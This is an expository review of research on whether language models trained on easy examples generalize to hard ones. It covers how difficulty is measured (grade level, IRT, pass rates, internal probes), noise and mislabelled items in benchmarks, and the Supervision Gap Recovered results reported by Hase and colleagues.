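# Easy-to-Hard Generalization in Language Models: Do Easy or Hard Training Examples Transfer Better?

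## What does it mean for training to carry over from easy examples to hard ones?

Easy-to-hard generalization is a language model's performance on hard test problems after training only on easy ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured it with examination questions. They put ten third-grade science questions and their answers into the prompt of Mixtral, an open model, and then gave it college-level questions in science, mathematics and computing. In one college question, the student has to work out the least time a machine with unlimited processors would need to execute several statements from a computer program. Mixtral did almost as well on the college questions after ten third-grade examples as after ten college examples.

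Hard-to-easy generalization, the reverse, is performance on easy test problems after training only on hard ones. Researchers disagree about which kind of example is more useful for training. Hase and colleagues found that easy examples improved performance on hard problems nearly as much as hard examples did. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, found that the hardest tenth of their problems gave by far the largest gains when a model learned from its own automatically checked attempts. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found that neither easy nor hard examples consistently improved performance across the whole range of difficulty.

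Whether training carries over from easy examples to hard ones matters partly because hard training data is expensive. Experts have to answer the questions, and they still make mistakes. Hase and colleagues note that people with doctorates or studying for them get as many as 40% of some specialized physics problems wrong, even though the problems have objective answers. If easy examples trained models just as well, a developer could buy more of them, with fewer errors, for the same money.

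The other reason is scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI on tasks whose results people cannot reliably judge. Training needs a signal of which outputs are good, and Amodei and colleagues pointed out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) that this signal is hard to provide when nobody can easily assess the outputs. If training on problems people can check carries over to those they can't, people can supervise the work they understand and rely on transfer for the rest.

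These two concerns can lead to different advice. A developer who is only short of money can still buy a few hard examples with correct answers, and wants to know whether they are worth the price. But a developer can't buy correct answers to unsolved scientific questions, because nobody knows them yet.

### Four ways of adapting a model

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, a stage called pretraining. Much of the science and mathematics in that writing influences the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Researchers then adapt the pretrained model to a particular task, and the experiments on difficulty use four methods to do this.

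In-context learning means putting worked examples in the prompt before the test question. Hase and colleagues count this as a form of training, although it doesn't change the model's weights. They used eight or ten examples because adding more brought diminishing returns.

A linear probe also leaves the model's weights unchanged. The researcher runs a question through the model once with each answer option attached and records the model's internal state each time as a list of numbers, *z*. A second list, *w*, contains the importance given to each of those numbers, and the prediction is the option with the highest weighted sum *w*·*z*. The researcher trains the probe by adjusting *w* on questions with known answers.

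Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further to reproduce given answers or solutions, which changes how the model itself computes. Kordi and colleagues updated every weight. Hase and colleagues used 160 examples per training run with QLoRA, a technique that uses less memory because it trains a small set of added weights on top of a compressed, frozen model.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model samples its own solutions to a problem, an automatic check compares each final answer with the correct one, and training makes solutions like the successful ones more likely. A training example therefore needs only a problem and its final answer, whereas supervised fine-tuning on mathematics usually needs a worked solution as well. Pikus and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an RLVR algorithm that scores each sampled solution against the others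 for the same problem.

### The benchmarks

Most of the test questions in this research come from exams written for people. *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) introduced the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, or ARC, which is unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles. It contains 7,787 multiple-choice science questions from standardized school tests for grades three to nine. In one third-grade question, pupils must say whether a ball rolling along the ground speeds up, slows down, stops or carries on as before when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. ARC is divided into an "Easy Set" and a "Challenge Set" by how hard the questions are for machines. A question went into the Challenge Set if two simple algorithms, one based on text search and the other on how often words occur together, both got it wrong. Both sets contain questions from every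 grade.

MMLU includes much more advanced questions. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced its 57 multiple-choice tasks, which range from elementary to professional level. Some of the questions come from practice material for real exams, such as the US licensing exam for psychologists. *MMLU-Pro* (2024) is a harder successor with up to ten answer options instead of four, more questions that require reasoning, and fewer trivial or faulty ones.

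Three benchmarks cover mathematics. GSM8K has about 8,500 grade-school word problems, and the model has to produce the numerical answer itself. In one problem, Scotland has 220 castles, 40% of them are ruins, and half of the ruins are unmanned. The solver must find the number of unmanned ruins. MATH consists of competition problems in subjects such as algebra, number theory and geometry, sorted into five difficulty levels. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong high-school students, with fifteen questions on each paper.

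BIG-Bench Hard differs from the others because its compilers chose tasks that language models of the time did badly on, drawing them from a larger collection called BIG-Bench. One task, which a patient child could do with a pencil, is to read a sequence of swaps and say who ends up with which object.

The older benchmarks no longer separate the best current models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 benchmarks and found that in 29 of them the leading models' scores were so close that they hardly distinguished the models. Several leading models score above 90% on MMLU, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), and the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MMLU scores for them. The newer MMLU-Pro is starting to have the same problem. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026),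 in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, found that Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly answered about 90% of the MMLU-Pro questions they used, without extended reasoning. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, now lists MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and a 500-problem version of MATH under "Legacy Evaluations" on its method page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

The experiments on easy and hard training used older or smaller models, which still had room to improve on most of these tests. Hase and colleagues' main model, Llama-2-70b, scored 48% on their selection of MMLU questions before it had seen any examples, compared with 25% for guessing. So "hard" in this literature means hard for a student, or for a fairly modest model of its time. The best models of late 2026 would find many of the same questions easy.

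### The basic comparison

The simplest experiment is to give a model the same test with no training for the task, after training on easy examples, and after training on hard examples. The score with no training is the zero-shot baseline. The other two scores mean little without it, because a pretrained model may already be good at the task. Llama-2-70b answered 86% of ARC questions correctly with no examples and 92% with ten examples of mixed difficulty, so a score of 91% after easy training would be mostly due to pretraining. On GSM8K the corresponding rise was from 5% to 56%, which leaves much more room for the choice of examples to affect the score.

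Hase and colleagues therefore compare gains. Their measure, the Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR), is the gain on hard tests from easy training divided by the gain from hard training:

SGR = (score after easy training − zero-shot baseline) / (score after hard training − zero-shot baseline)

Suppose a model gets 50% of the hard problems right without training, 57% after training on easy examples and 60% after training on hard ones. Easy training has then recovered seven of the ten points that hard training gains, an SGR of 70%. An SGR of 100% means easy examples work as well as hard ones, and 0% means they work no better than no training. In the situations that concern people working on oversight, nobody can label the hard examples, so a model could not be trained on them. The experiment includes such a model to measure how much those labels would have helped.

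Whether easy or hard training examples transfer better can depend on which problems are in the test, so results from different tests can differ without contradicting each other. Hase and colleagues mostly tested on hard problems alone. On GSM8K, training on easy examples gave somewhat worse results than training on hard ones when the test problems were hard, but about equally good results across problems of every difficulty. On easy test problems, the better training set varied by benchmark. Pikus and colleagues tested on held-out problems of all difficulties from the benchmark they had trained on, and added an AIME exam to check performance on much harder problems. Kordi and colleagues sorted each benchmark into ten equal groups by difficulty, then trained a model on one group and tested it on the other nine, so a single experiment covered transfer from easy to hard and from hard to easy.

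The researcher also has to decide what to hold equal. Pikus and colleagues compared sets of the same size, each a tenth of the available problems, and kept the number of training steps and the number of attempts per problem the same. They present their findings as advice for people with a limited annotation budget, but they measure that budget in examples. This is equivalent to measuring it in money only if a hard problem costs no more to prepare than an easy one.

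Hase and colleagues compared easy and hard training data under two assumptions about labelling. In one comparison, they assumed that a hard example costs twice as much to label, so they compared training on 20 hard examples with training on 40 easy ones. They based this ratio on their MMLU questions, of which 1,143 were at high-school level and 603 at college level. Training on the easy examples gave the better score on hard problems more often than not. In the other, they assumed that hard examples are mislabelled twice as often, and training on easy examples gave better results once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. Both ratios are plausible but assumed, and hard examples would do better in a field where hard problems come with reliable answers at little extra cost.

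### Choosing examples and ordering them

All three studies are about which examples to include in training. Curriculum learning, an older line of research, is about their order, usually with the easy ones first. A model in a curriculum experiment eventually trains on the hard examples, whereas a model in the easy condition of Hase and colleagues never does.

Evidence about the order of training examples is therefore of little use for deciding which examples to train on. If a curriculum improves performance on hard problems, the hard examples at the end may have produced much of the improvement. Easy examples might also help prepare a model for hard ones even if training on easy examples alone works poorly. Kordi and colleagues, who trained on one level of difficulty at a time, leave open whether a curriculum built on their difficulty rankings would produce gains across a wider range of difficulty.

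Some reinforcement learning methods do both at once. They re-estimate how difficult each problem is for the model as it improves and favour problems of moderate difficulty at each stage, so the selection changes over time. Pikus and colleagues distinguish such "online" methods from their own, in which they measured difficulty once, before training, and used the same tenth of the problems throughout.

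## How is the difficulty of an example measured, and do the measures agree?

Researchers measure the difficulty of a training example either by estimating how hard it would be for people or by recording how well models do on it. The two kinds of measure often disagree about which examples are hard. With model-based measures, an example can also look hard because models got it wrong by chance or because its answer key is wrong.

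### Measures based on people

Hase and colleagues used six human measures of difficulty, including grade level, the stage of education at which a person could typically answer the question. On ARC, they counted questions from grades three to five as easy and those from grade eight as hard. Grade level is a good measure only if material taught later is harder. That is a reasonable assumption for pupils, but it is less obviously true for a language model, which didn't learn its subjects in school order.

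An expert rating is a specialist's overall judgement of difficulty, given on ARC as a score from one to three. It can reflect anything that makes a question hard, but it relies on experts being able to tell what other people, or models, will struggle with. Bloom's taxonomy, from educational research, ranks questions by the kind of thinking they require, from remembering, through understanding, applying and analysing, to evaluating. It treats analysing as harder than remembering, but an obscure fact can be harder to recall than a simple situation is to analyse.

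Length is a crude measure of difficulty, but it is easier to collect because it needs no expert. Hase and colleagues counted the words in each question, assuming that longer questions contain more premises or concepts, and the characters in each answer, assuming that longer answers are more specific or complex. They did not use answer length for StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no trivia questions, because it would only have distinguished "yes" answers from "no" answers.

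The last human measure is the number of reasoning steps, or smaller problems whose solutions must be combined. Hase and colleagues counted the steps in human-written solutions. The castle problem from GSM8K takes two steps: 40% of 220 is 88, and half of 88 is 44. They classified GSM8K problems with two or three steps as easy and those with six to eleven as hard. The count treats every step as equally difficult and depends on the method the writer chose.

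None of these six measures records whether people actually got the question right.

### Measures based on models

Minimum description length measures how readily models learn to answer a question from other examples of the same task. The name comes from data compression, where an answer takes more bits to record if the model gives it a low probability. Hase and colleagues trained four models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, on sets of 5, 20, 80, 340 and 900 examples. After each round they recorded the probability the model gave the correct answer. They then averaged these probabilities for each question and treated a lower average as a sign of a harder question.

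The small models represented people who can't label the hard questions, and a much larger model the AI those people want to train. This works only if the small models are reasonably good at the task. On GSM8K they did so badly that Hase and colleagues dropped the measure.

A pass rate is the share of a model's sampled attempts at a problem that are correct, so a model that succeeds in two of eight attempts has a pass rate of 25%. It is the most direct measure of what a particular model can do, but it applies only to that model and can change if the model is trained further or allowed to reason for longer. It is reliable only if the researcher samples enough attempts and the answer key is right.

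Item response theory (IRT) estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together, from a table of right and wrong answers. Testing organisations have long used it for exams such as the SAT. Kordi and colleagues used it with language models in place of students.

### The Rasch model

The simplest version of IRT is the Rasch model, which gives each test-taker one number for ability and each question one number for difficulty:

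P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. Suppose model A has an ability of 2 and model B an ability of 0, and they face an easy question with a difficulty of −1 and a hard one with a difficulty of 1. For model A on the easy question, ability minus difficulty is 3, and 1 / (1 + exp(−3)) is about 0.95. The other chances follow in the same way:

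| | Easy question (−1) | Hard question (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (ability 2) | 95% | 73% |
| Model B (ability 0) | 73% | 27% |

Model B is as likely to answer the easy question correctly as model A is to answer the hard one, because the gap between ability and difficulty is 1 in both cases.

In practice, researchers start with the right and wrong answers and find the abilities and difficulties that best explain them. The best-fitting difficulty for a question is the one at which the expected number of correct answers matches the observed number. So if every model has answered every question, the Rasch model ranks the questions in the same order as a count of how many models got each one right. It has a bigger advantage over counting when different models have answered different questions, because it can adjust for the fact that some questions were answered by stronger models.

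Kordi and colleagues took models' answers from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site for benchmark results. The number of models ranged from 4,354 for BIG-Bench Hard to 5,870 for GSM8K. They fitted the Rasch model to each benchmark separately and used the estimated difficulties to form their ten groups, so "easy" means easy relative to the rest of the benchmark. The leaderboard used only the hardest level of MATH problems, so MATH's compilers considered even the easiest tenth very hard.

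The Rasch model assumes that all the answers in a benchmark reflect a single ability. It also ignores guessing, although a weak model will get about a quarter of four-option questions right by chance. Kordi and colleagues tried more complex versions of IRT that account for guessing and other factors, but these gave strange results. One version put questions that no model had answered correctly near the middle of the difficulty scale.

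The Rasch rankings of the questions hardly changed when Kordi and colleagues refitted them using a random quarter of the models. Two newer Qwen3 models, whose answers they had not used, also scored lower on the groups ranked as harder. But a random quarter of the leaderboard contains the same mix of models as the whole, so the refit provides little evidence about whether the same questions would be hard for much stronger models. Kordi and colleagues accept that difficulty could shift as models improve.

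### How far the measures agree

Researchers compare two measures of difficulty with a Spearman rank correlation. It is 1 if both measures rank the questions in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

Hase and colleagues found fairly low correlations among their difficulty measures, yet Llama-2-70b's accuracy fell as questions got harder by every measure except answer length on MMLU. Weakly correlated measures can each track accuracy if they capture different things that make questions hard. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of short third-grade, long third-grade, short eighth-grade and long eighth-grade questions, and a model scores 90%, 80%, 80% and 70% on them. Length and grade are uncorrelated, but average accuracy falls from 85% to 75% both from short to long questions and from third to eighth grade.

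Kordi and colleagues compared human measures with their IRT scores and found that most of the correlations were weak. These are the strongest ones they report, with some of those below zero:

| Benchmark | Human measure | Rank correlation with IRT difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | Answer length | 0.56 |
| GSM8K | Reasoning steps | 0.49 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Question length | 0.42 |
| MATH | Reasoning steps | −0.08 |
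| MuSR (puzzles set in long stories) | Answer length | −0.13 |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer length | −0.28 |

No human measure of difficulty works well on every benchmark. The number of reasoning steps moderately predicts difficulty for models on GSM8K but does not predict it on MATH. Longer answers are associated with harder questions on MATH but easier ones on MMLU-Pro.

Grade level and IRT difficulty can disagree widely on individual questions. A third-grade question about pushing a rolling ball falls in the hardest tenth of ARC by IRT, and Llama 3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and Mixtral all got it wrong. An eighth-grade question about the harm a dam can do to a river falls in the easiest tenth.

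Some of the weak correlations may come from the choice of questions. Correlations tend to shrink when questions cover a narrow range of difficulty, and Kordi and colleagues used only the top level of MATH. Their ARC questions came from the Challenge Set, which excludes questions that simple algorithms could answer. Human measures might agree better with IRT across a wider range. Even so, sorting these benchmarks by grade or length produces a very different "hard" group than sorting them by model performance.

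### Difficulty inside the model

Measuring difficulty from a model's internal state gives rather different results. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes on 60 models to predict a problem's difficulty from the model's internal state after it had read the problem but before it began to answer. The problems already had difficulty scores, which were based on students' results for the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), a contest for school students, and on language models' results for GSM8K.

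The best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the student-based scores on AMC, and 0.58 with the model-based scores on GSM8K. On problems from the programming contest site Codeforces, where the scores also reflect human performance, the best correlation was 0.81. Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models represent human difficulty better than difficulty for models. But the human and model scores were for different problems, and grade-school arithmetic problems may be harder to rank by difficulty than competition mathematics problems.

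Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, removed that objection by using the same AMC problems for both kinds of difficulty. Their probes reached correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 with student-based difficulty, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own pass rate. Noise explains part of the gap, because the pass rates for one model, GPT-OSS-20B, came from five attempts per problem. But it is unlikely to explain all of it, because the correlation was still only 0.64 when they sampled 50 attempts from two smaller Qwen models.

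The high figures for human difficulty are also less remarkable because a simple statistical method that used only the words in each problem reached 0.72 to 0.74. Much of a contest problem's difficulty for students can therefore be predicted from its vocabulary. Problem length was a poor predictor, with a correlation of 0.15.

A model can represent how hard problems are for people without having trouble with the same problems. GPT-OSS-20B wrote longer solutions to problems that students found hard, even when it could solve them reliably. As Lugoloobi and colleagues allowed it more reasoning, the correlation between student-based difficulty and a probe's prediction of the model's own difficulty fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45. The probe predicted the model's failures better than the student-based scores did.

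These correlations are still higher than most of those Kordi and colleagues found. One likely reason is that students' results measure human difficulty better than grade level or length does. The comparison is loose, though, because it uses a probe's predictions instead of measured pass rates and covers only one mathematics contest.

Lugoloobi and Russell also tracked probes for the two kinds of difficulty while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained with GRPO. Probes for student-based difficulty stayed about as accurate or improved, while probes for the model-based GSM8K scores lost up to half their accuracy in some layers. They suggest that human scores are the more stable guide during training. But they trained only one small model, once, and scores based on other models' past answers would probably fit a model less well as it improves.

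### Noise in pass rates

A pass rate from a few attempts is a rough estimate. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time, the chance that five attempts all fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With eight attempts, it is still about 17%.

The error from estimating a model's success rate with only a few attempts matters most for researchers who want the hardest problems. Suppose a collection includes 100 problems that a model never solves and 300 that it solves 20% of the time. After five attempts at each problem, the model will have no successes on all 100 of the first group and about 98 of the second, so about half of the problems that look impossible are ones it can sometimes solve.

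Chen, He and Zhao described a group of hard problems that a model occasionally solved but hardly improved on during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and called them unlearnable. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), Chakma, Sakib and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 1,023 MATH problems. They trained it five times, changing only the random seed. The model did improve on the "unlearnable" problems, at about a third of the rate it improved on the learnable ones.

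The membership of this slow-learning group was much less certain. Chakma and colleagues began with the 292 problems that a reference model had solved in no more than 10% of 128 attempts. Chen, He and Zhao were interested in problems that a model fails to learn from despite some successes, so their rule also removes problems that earned no reward in training. Applied across the five runs, the rule removes a problem if it earned no reward in at least one of them, which left 74. When Chakma and colleagues removed only the problems that earned no reward in all five runs, 228 remained. Using any single run left between 145 and 150.

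The choice of rule matters so much because chances compound across runs. Suppose a problem has a 20% chance of earning no reward in each of the five runs. It has only a 33% chance of earning a reward in all five, so the stricter rule will probably remove it. The chance that it earns nothing in all five is about one in 3,000, so the looser rule will almost certainly keep it. With more runs, the stricter rule removes more problems and the looser rule removes fewer. Earning no reward in training was also a poor sign that the model couldn't solve a problem. Of the 218 problems that the stricter rule removed, the model solved 116 at least once in a later test of 128 attempts.

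Most of the disagreement between training runs came from the sampling of attempts. Chakma and colleagues measured the overlap between two groups of problems as the number in both divided by the number in either. When they tested the same model twice, with 32 attempts per problem each time, the overlap between the two hard groups was 0.80. For models from separate training runs, it was 0.75.

Chakma and colleagues then estimated how many attempts per problem two independent tests would need to pick out mostly the same hard problems. The expected overlap was 0.63 with eight attempts and 0.73 with 16. An overlap of 0.80 would take about 40 attempts, and they projected that 0.90 would take 242. These numbers apply to one model, one set of problems and a cut-off of 10%, and they depend on how many problems lie close to the cut-off. Pooling the attempts also increased the overlap. It was 0.88 when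 they used all 128 attempts to make one decision, and 0.79 when they split the attempts into four batches and kept only the problems that looked hard in every batch.

An unreliable hard group doesn't necessarily harm training. Chakma and colleagues trained models after removing two very different amounts of usable data. The models' final accuracy differed by less than one percentage point, though the experiment was too small to rule out a difference of that size. This unreliability matters more for claims about particular problems, such as the claim that a model can't learn them.

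Kordi and colleagues' rankings have much less of this noise because thousands of models contributed to each question's score. But the rankings reflect a large group of models, and the model a researcher wants to train may differ from that group.

### Faulty questions among the hardest

A question with a wrong answer key looks very hard, because good models are marked wrong when they answer it correctly. A set of questions chosen because models fail them therefore tends to include questions with wrong keys.

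In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) trained a model on each of several language datasets and recorded, after every pass through the data, the probability it gave to each example's listed answer. They called the average of these probabilities "confidence" and their spread "variability". Examples with low confidence and low variability were "hard-to-learn", meaning that the model gave the listed answer a low probability throughout training. Many of these examples turned out to have the wrong label. In one, Amy's handwriting is meticulous and Cynthia's is sloppy, but Amy is listed as the careless one.

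Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) got a similar result in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*. They used another model-based measure, which estimates how much an example's text helps a model predict its label. The hard-to-learn examples, which are often mislabelled, had the lowest scores. So switching to a different model-based measure doesn't separate mislabelled examples from difficult ones.

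Mathematics benchmarks have faulty questions too. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave 300 GSM8K questions to a range of leading models and inspected every question that at least one model missed. Of these, one had a wrong reference answer and 26 were badly written. One of the badly written questions mentions ten stalls of cows and later "the twenty stalls".

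These 27 questions accounted for 48% of the models' errors. On average, a model missed about five of them, or 18%, and about 2% of the rest. This gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because Vendrow and colleagues didn't inspect questions that every model got right, and some of those could be faulty too. Faulty questions accounted for 77% of the errors on SVAMP, another set of arithmetic word problems, but only 5% on MMLU's high-school mathematics questions.

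Kordi and colleagues checked their hardest groups for faulty labels and found no systematic problem. In the hardest tenth of GSM8K, about 132 questions, they found five wrong answers, or just under 4%, which is too few to explain why the group as a whole is hard. That rate is still well above the one wrong answer in 300 that Vendrow and colleagues found, although the comparison is rough because the numbers are so small. The true share of faulty questions in the hardest tenth could be higher than 4%, because this count covers only wrong answers, and nearly all of the faults in the GSM8K audit were in the wording of the questions.

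The share of faulty questions in a hardest group depends partly on the models used to choose it. Weak models fail many sound questions, so faulty ones make up a small share of their failures. As models improve, they solve more of the sound questions but still fail the faulty ones, so faulty questions make up more of the hardest group.

In supervised fine-tuning, a wrong label trains the model to give a wrong answer. In RLVR, the automatic check rejects correct solutions to a mislabelled problem and rewards any attempt that reaches the listed answer. If every attempt fails, all attempts get the same reward, so GRPO gets no training signal from the problem. Faulty questions also distort the test. If 10% of a hard test group has wrong answers listed, a model that solves every problem correctly will score only 90%, and the gains from any kind of training will look smaller than they are.

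## How close does training on easy examples come to training on hard ones?

In most of Hase and colleagues' tests, training on easy examples produced 70% to 100% of the improvement on hard questions that training on hard examples did. The two kinds of training gave almost the same results on school science questions and differed most on math problems with many steps. The tests used models available at the start of 2024, so whether the results apply to today's models depends partly on why the easy examples worked.

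### The design of the experiment

Hase and colleagues used questions from four benchmarks. They took 4,521 school science questions from ARC and 1,746 questions from MMLU on mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry and computing. They also took 2,290 yes-or-no trivia questions from StrategyQA that require combining separate facts. They tested on only about 2,000 of the GSM8K word problems because generating step-by-step solutions with a large model was slow.

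They split each benchmark into easy and hard questions using whichever of the seven difficulty measures they had data for, and left out any questions in the middle. On MMLU, high-school questions were easy and college questions hard. On StrategyQA, easy questions needed one or two facts and hard ones four or five. On ARC, experts had rated the easy questions 1 and the hard ones 3. Under Bloom's taxonomy, the easy ARC questions called for remembering or understanding, and the hard ones for analysing or evaluating. For question length, answer length and minimum description length, the lowest 30% of questions counted as easy and the highest 30% as hard.

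The main model was Llama-2-70b, which had been pretrained but not trained further as a chatbot. Hase and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment with its chat version, with Llama-2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, and with Mixtral-8x7B and Qwen-72B. Prompts held ten examples for ARC and MMLU, and eight for StrategyQA and GSM8K, where the examples usually included written reasoning. Linear probes and QLoRA were limited to 160 training examples because hard questions were scarce. MMLU had only 603 at college level, and questions used for training could not also be used for testing. The researchers ran each comparison five times with different randomly chosen examples.

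The college question about a machine with unlimited processors is one example of improvement. With no examples in the prompt, Llama-2-70b gave the right answer, three time units, a probability of 22%, below a wrong answer at 32%. With four high-school computing examples, the right answer ranked first at 27.1%, just above a wrong one at 26.7%.

### When the ratio becomes unstable

The Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR) divides the gain from easy training by the gain from hard training, so small errors in the scores matter more when the gain from hard training is small. If hard training adds *H* points, a one-point error in the easy score changes the SGR by 1/*H*. In the earlier example, hard training raises the score from 50% to 60%, so a one-point error in the easy score of 57% would move the SGR from 70% to 60% or 80%.

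Suppose instead that hard training adds only one point and easy training adds 0.7. The SGR is still 70%, but the same one-point error would move it to −30% or 170%. If the hard score came out at 50.1% instead of 51%, the SGR would be 700%.

One experiment came close to this. On hard StrategyQA questions, without written reasoning in the prompt, Llama-2-70b scored 60.9% with no examples, 67.5% with easy examples and 61.0% with hard ones. The SGR is about 6,600% because the hard examples barely helped, so it isn't a useful measure of how good the easy ones were.

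The share of the gain that easy training recovers also depends on the baseline. Hase and colleagues measured gains from the large model's own score without training. OpenAI researchers working on a related problem at the same time measured them from the score of the weaker model that supplied the labels. If that weaker model scored 40% in the first example, easy training would have recovered 17 of 20 points, or 85%, though the large model would perform no better. Hase and colleagues' baseline is more demanding whenever the large model beats the weaker one before training, as it did in their experiments.

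### Results on hard questions

The table gives the SGR for Llama-2-70b on hard questions only. The 95% intervals are for prompting and account for both the limited number of test questions and the differences between the five runs.

| Benchmark | Difficulty measure | Prompt examples | 95% interval | Linear probe | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Grade level | 96% | 86% to 106% | 110% | 114% |
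| ARC | Expert rating | 98% | 62% to 134% | 121% | 108% |
| ARC | Bloom's taxonomy | 100% | 80% to 120% | 98% | 114% |
| MMLU | High school or college | 97% | 38% to 156% | 69% | 74% |
| StrategyQA | Reasoning steps | 72% | −21% to 165% | 61% | 69% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning steps | 79% | 19% to 139% | – | 50% |

GSM8K has no linear probe result because it has no answer options for a probe to choose between.

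The intervals are much wider than the headline range suggests. Hase and colleagues call the prompting results statistically significant, but they test whether the SGR is above zero, which would only show that easy examples are better than none. The StrategyQA result narrowly fails even that test at the usual 5% level. Showing that easy examples are nearly as good as hard ones would require a high lower bound, and the lower bound is above 70% only for two of the ARC measures.

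On hard ARC questions, the raw scores for prompts with easy and hard examples were within 0.2 percentage points of each other under all three measures of difficulty. When grade level defined difficulty, for instance, the scores were 89.7% with easy examples and 89.9% with hard ones. On college MMLU questions they were 53.5% and 53.6%. The gap was about two points on StrategyQA (66.2% and 68.3%) and four and a half on GSM8K (23.7% and 28.2%). So "nearly as good" is a fair description of the science results, but a less accurate one for questions that require several steps of reasoning.

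The other difficulty measures gave less consistent results. When Hase and colleagues sorted ARC and MMLU questions by length, easy examples recovered a little under 70% of the gain. On StrategyQA, also sorted by length, the model scored 60.7% with no examples, 64.2% with short questions and 68.8% with long ones, so the short questions recovered only 43% of the gain.

Minimum description length rates questions by how hard smaller models find them. On the StrategyQA questions it rated hardest, Llama-2-70b scored 27% with no examples, 67% with easy ones and 84% with hard ones. The SGR is 70%, the bottom of the reported range, but easy examples still left the model 17 points behind. The 27% score is also far worse than guessing on yes-or-no questions. One possible reason is that the smaller models favoured one answer, so most of the questions they got wrong had the other. Hard examples would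 then have shown Llama-2-70b which answer to favour, and part of their advantage would have been unrelated to reasoning.

### Problems with many steps

QLoRA on GSM8K gave the lowest SGR in the table, at 50%. Hase and colleagues downplay this because training on easy and hard examples worked equally well when the test included problems of every difficulty. This holds for the prompting results they report, where both kinds of example led to scores between 45% and 46%.

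But the tie averages two opposite results. On easy GSM8K problems, easy examples led hard ones by 68% to 62%, while on hard problems, hard examples led by 28% to 24%. Only 333 of the 2,065 test problems were hard, so they had little effect on the total. A developer who wants a model for grade-school arithmetic of all difficulties could reasonably use either set. But whether easy training is enough for hard problems depends on the scores on those problems, where easy examples are still four points behind. The all-difficulty scores also come from prompting, so they don't show whether the larger gap with QLoRA would close.

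GSM8K's very low baseline probably also makes the easy examples look better than they are. Llama-2-70b solved about 5% of the problems when its prompt contained only a general instruction to think step by step. Any worked solutions, however simple, might have helped it lay out its reasoning and state an answer. If trivial worked examples would have raised its score on hard problems to 20%, then easy examples added only 3.7 points beyond that and hard ones 8.2, so the easy ones recovered 45% of the remaining gain. The real figure is unknown because Hase and colleagues tried trivial examples only on MMLU and StrategyQA.

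### Widening the gap between training and test

High-school examples are not much easier than college questions. To test a larger gap in difficulty, Hase and colleagues prompted the models with third-grade and eighth-grade science questions from ARC and tested them on the same college questions from MMLU.

| Examples in the prompt | Llama-2-70b score | SGR | Mixtral score | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
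| None | 48.3% | 0% | 48.6% | 0% |
| Third grade | 51.3% | 57% | 52.8% | 64% |
| Eighth grade | 52.2% | 74% | 53.9% | 80% |
| High school | 53.5% | 98% | 55.3% | 102% |
| College | 53.6% | 100% | 55.2% | 100% |

Both models did worse as the examples got easier. For Llama-2-70b, moving from eighth-grade to third-grade examples cut the SGR from 74% to 57%, but this was a drop of only 0.9 percentage points in accuracy, or about five of the 603 college questions. With Qwen-72B and the chat version of Llama-2-70b, third-grade examples gave accuracy within a percentage point of college ones.

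Some of the decline could reflect a mismatch in subject or style rather than difficulty, because the third-grade and eighth-grade questions come from a different benchmark, which covers science but not college subjects such as computing. A cleaner test would vary only the grade, with all questions from the same subject and source.

Model size made no consistent difference. On college MMLU questions, high-school examples raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 from 31.2% to 35.8%, slightly above the 35.4% it reached with college examples. The middle model, with 13 billion parameters, scored 38.0% with no examples, 39.2% with high-school ones and 39.6% with college ones, which gives an SGR of 75%. Hase and colleagues describe the SGR as near 100% at every size, but with only 1.6 points to recover, the difference between 75% and 100% is two or three questions.

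### Cost and wrong labels

If easy examples are nearly as good as hard ones, a developer can often do better by buying more easy examples. Hase and colleagues compared the two using linear probes on Llama-2-70b, with training sets of 10 to 320 examples. When they assumed that hard examples cost twice as much, training on easy examples usually worked better.

The benefit of extra easy examples depends on whether more data still improves the model. Suppose 20 hard examples raise a model's score by 4 points and 20 easy ones raise it by 2.8, an SGR of 70%. If 40 easy examples cost the same as 20 hard ones, they are the better choice only if the second 20 add more than 1.2 points. Linear probes do improve with more data. Prompts improved little beyond eight or ten examples, so extra easy examples help less there, though on ARC and MMLU easy examples already did almost as well as hard ones.

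The two-to-one price ratio is the weakest part of the argument because it comes from the number of college and high-school questions in MMLU, which doesn't measure what they cost to write or answer. A specialist's time could easily cost more than twice as much as a schoolteacher's.

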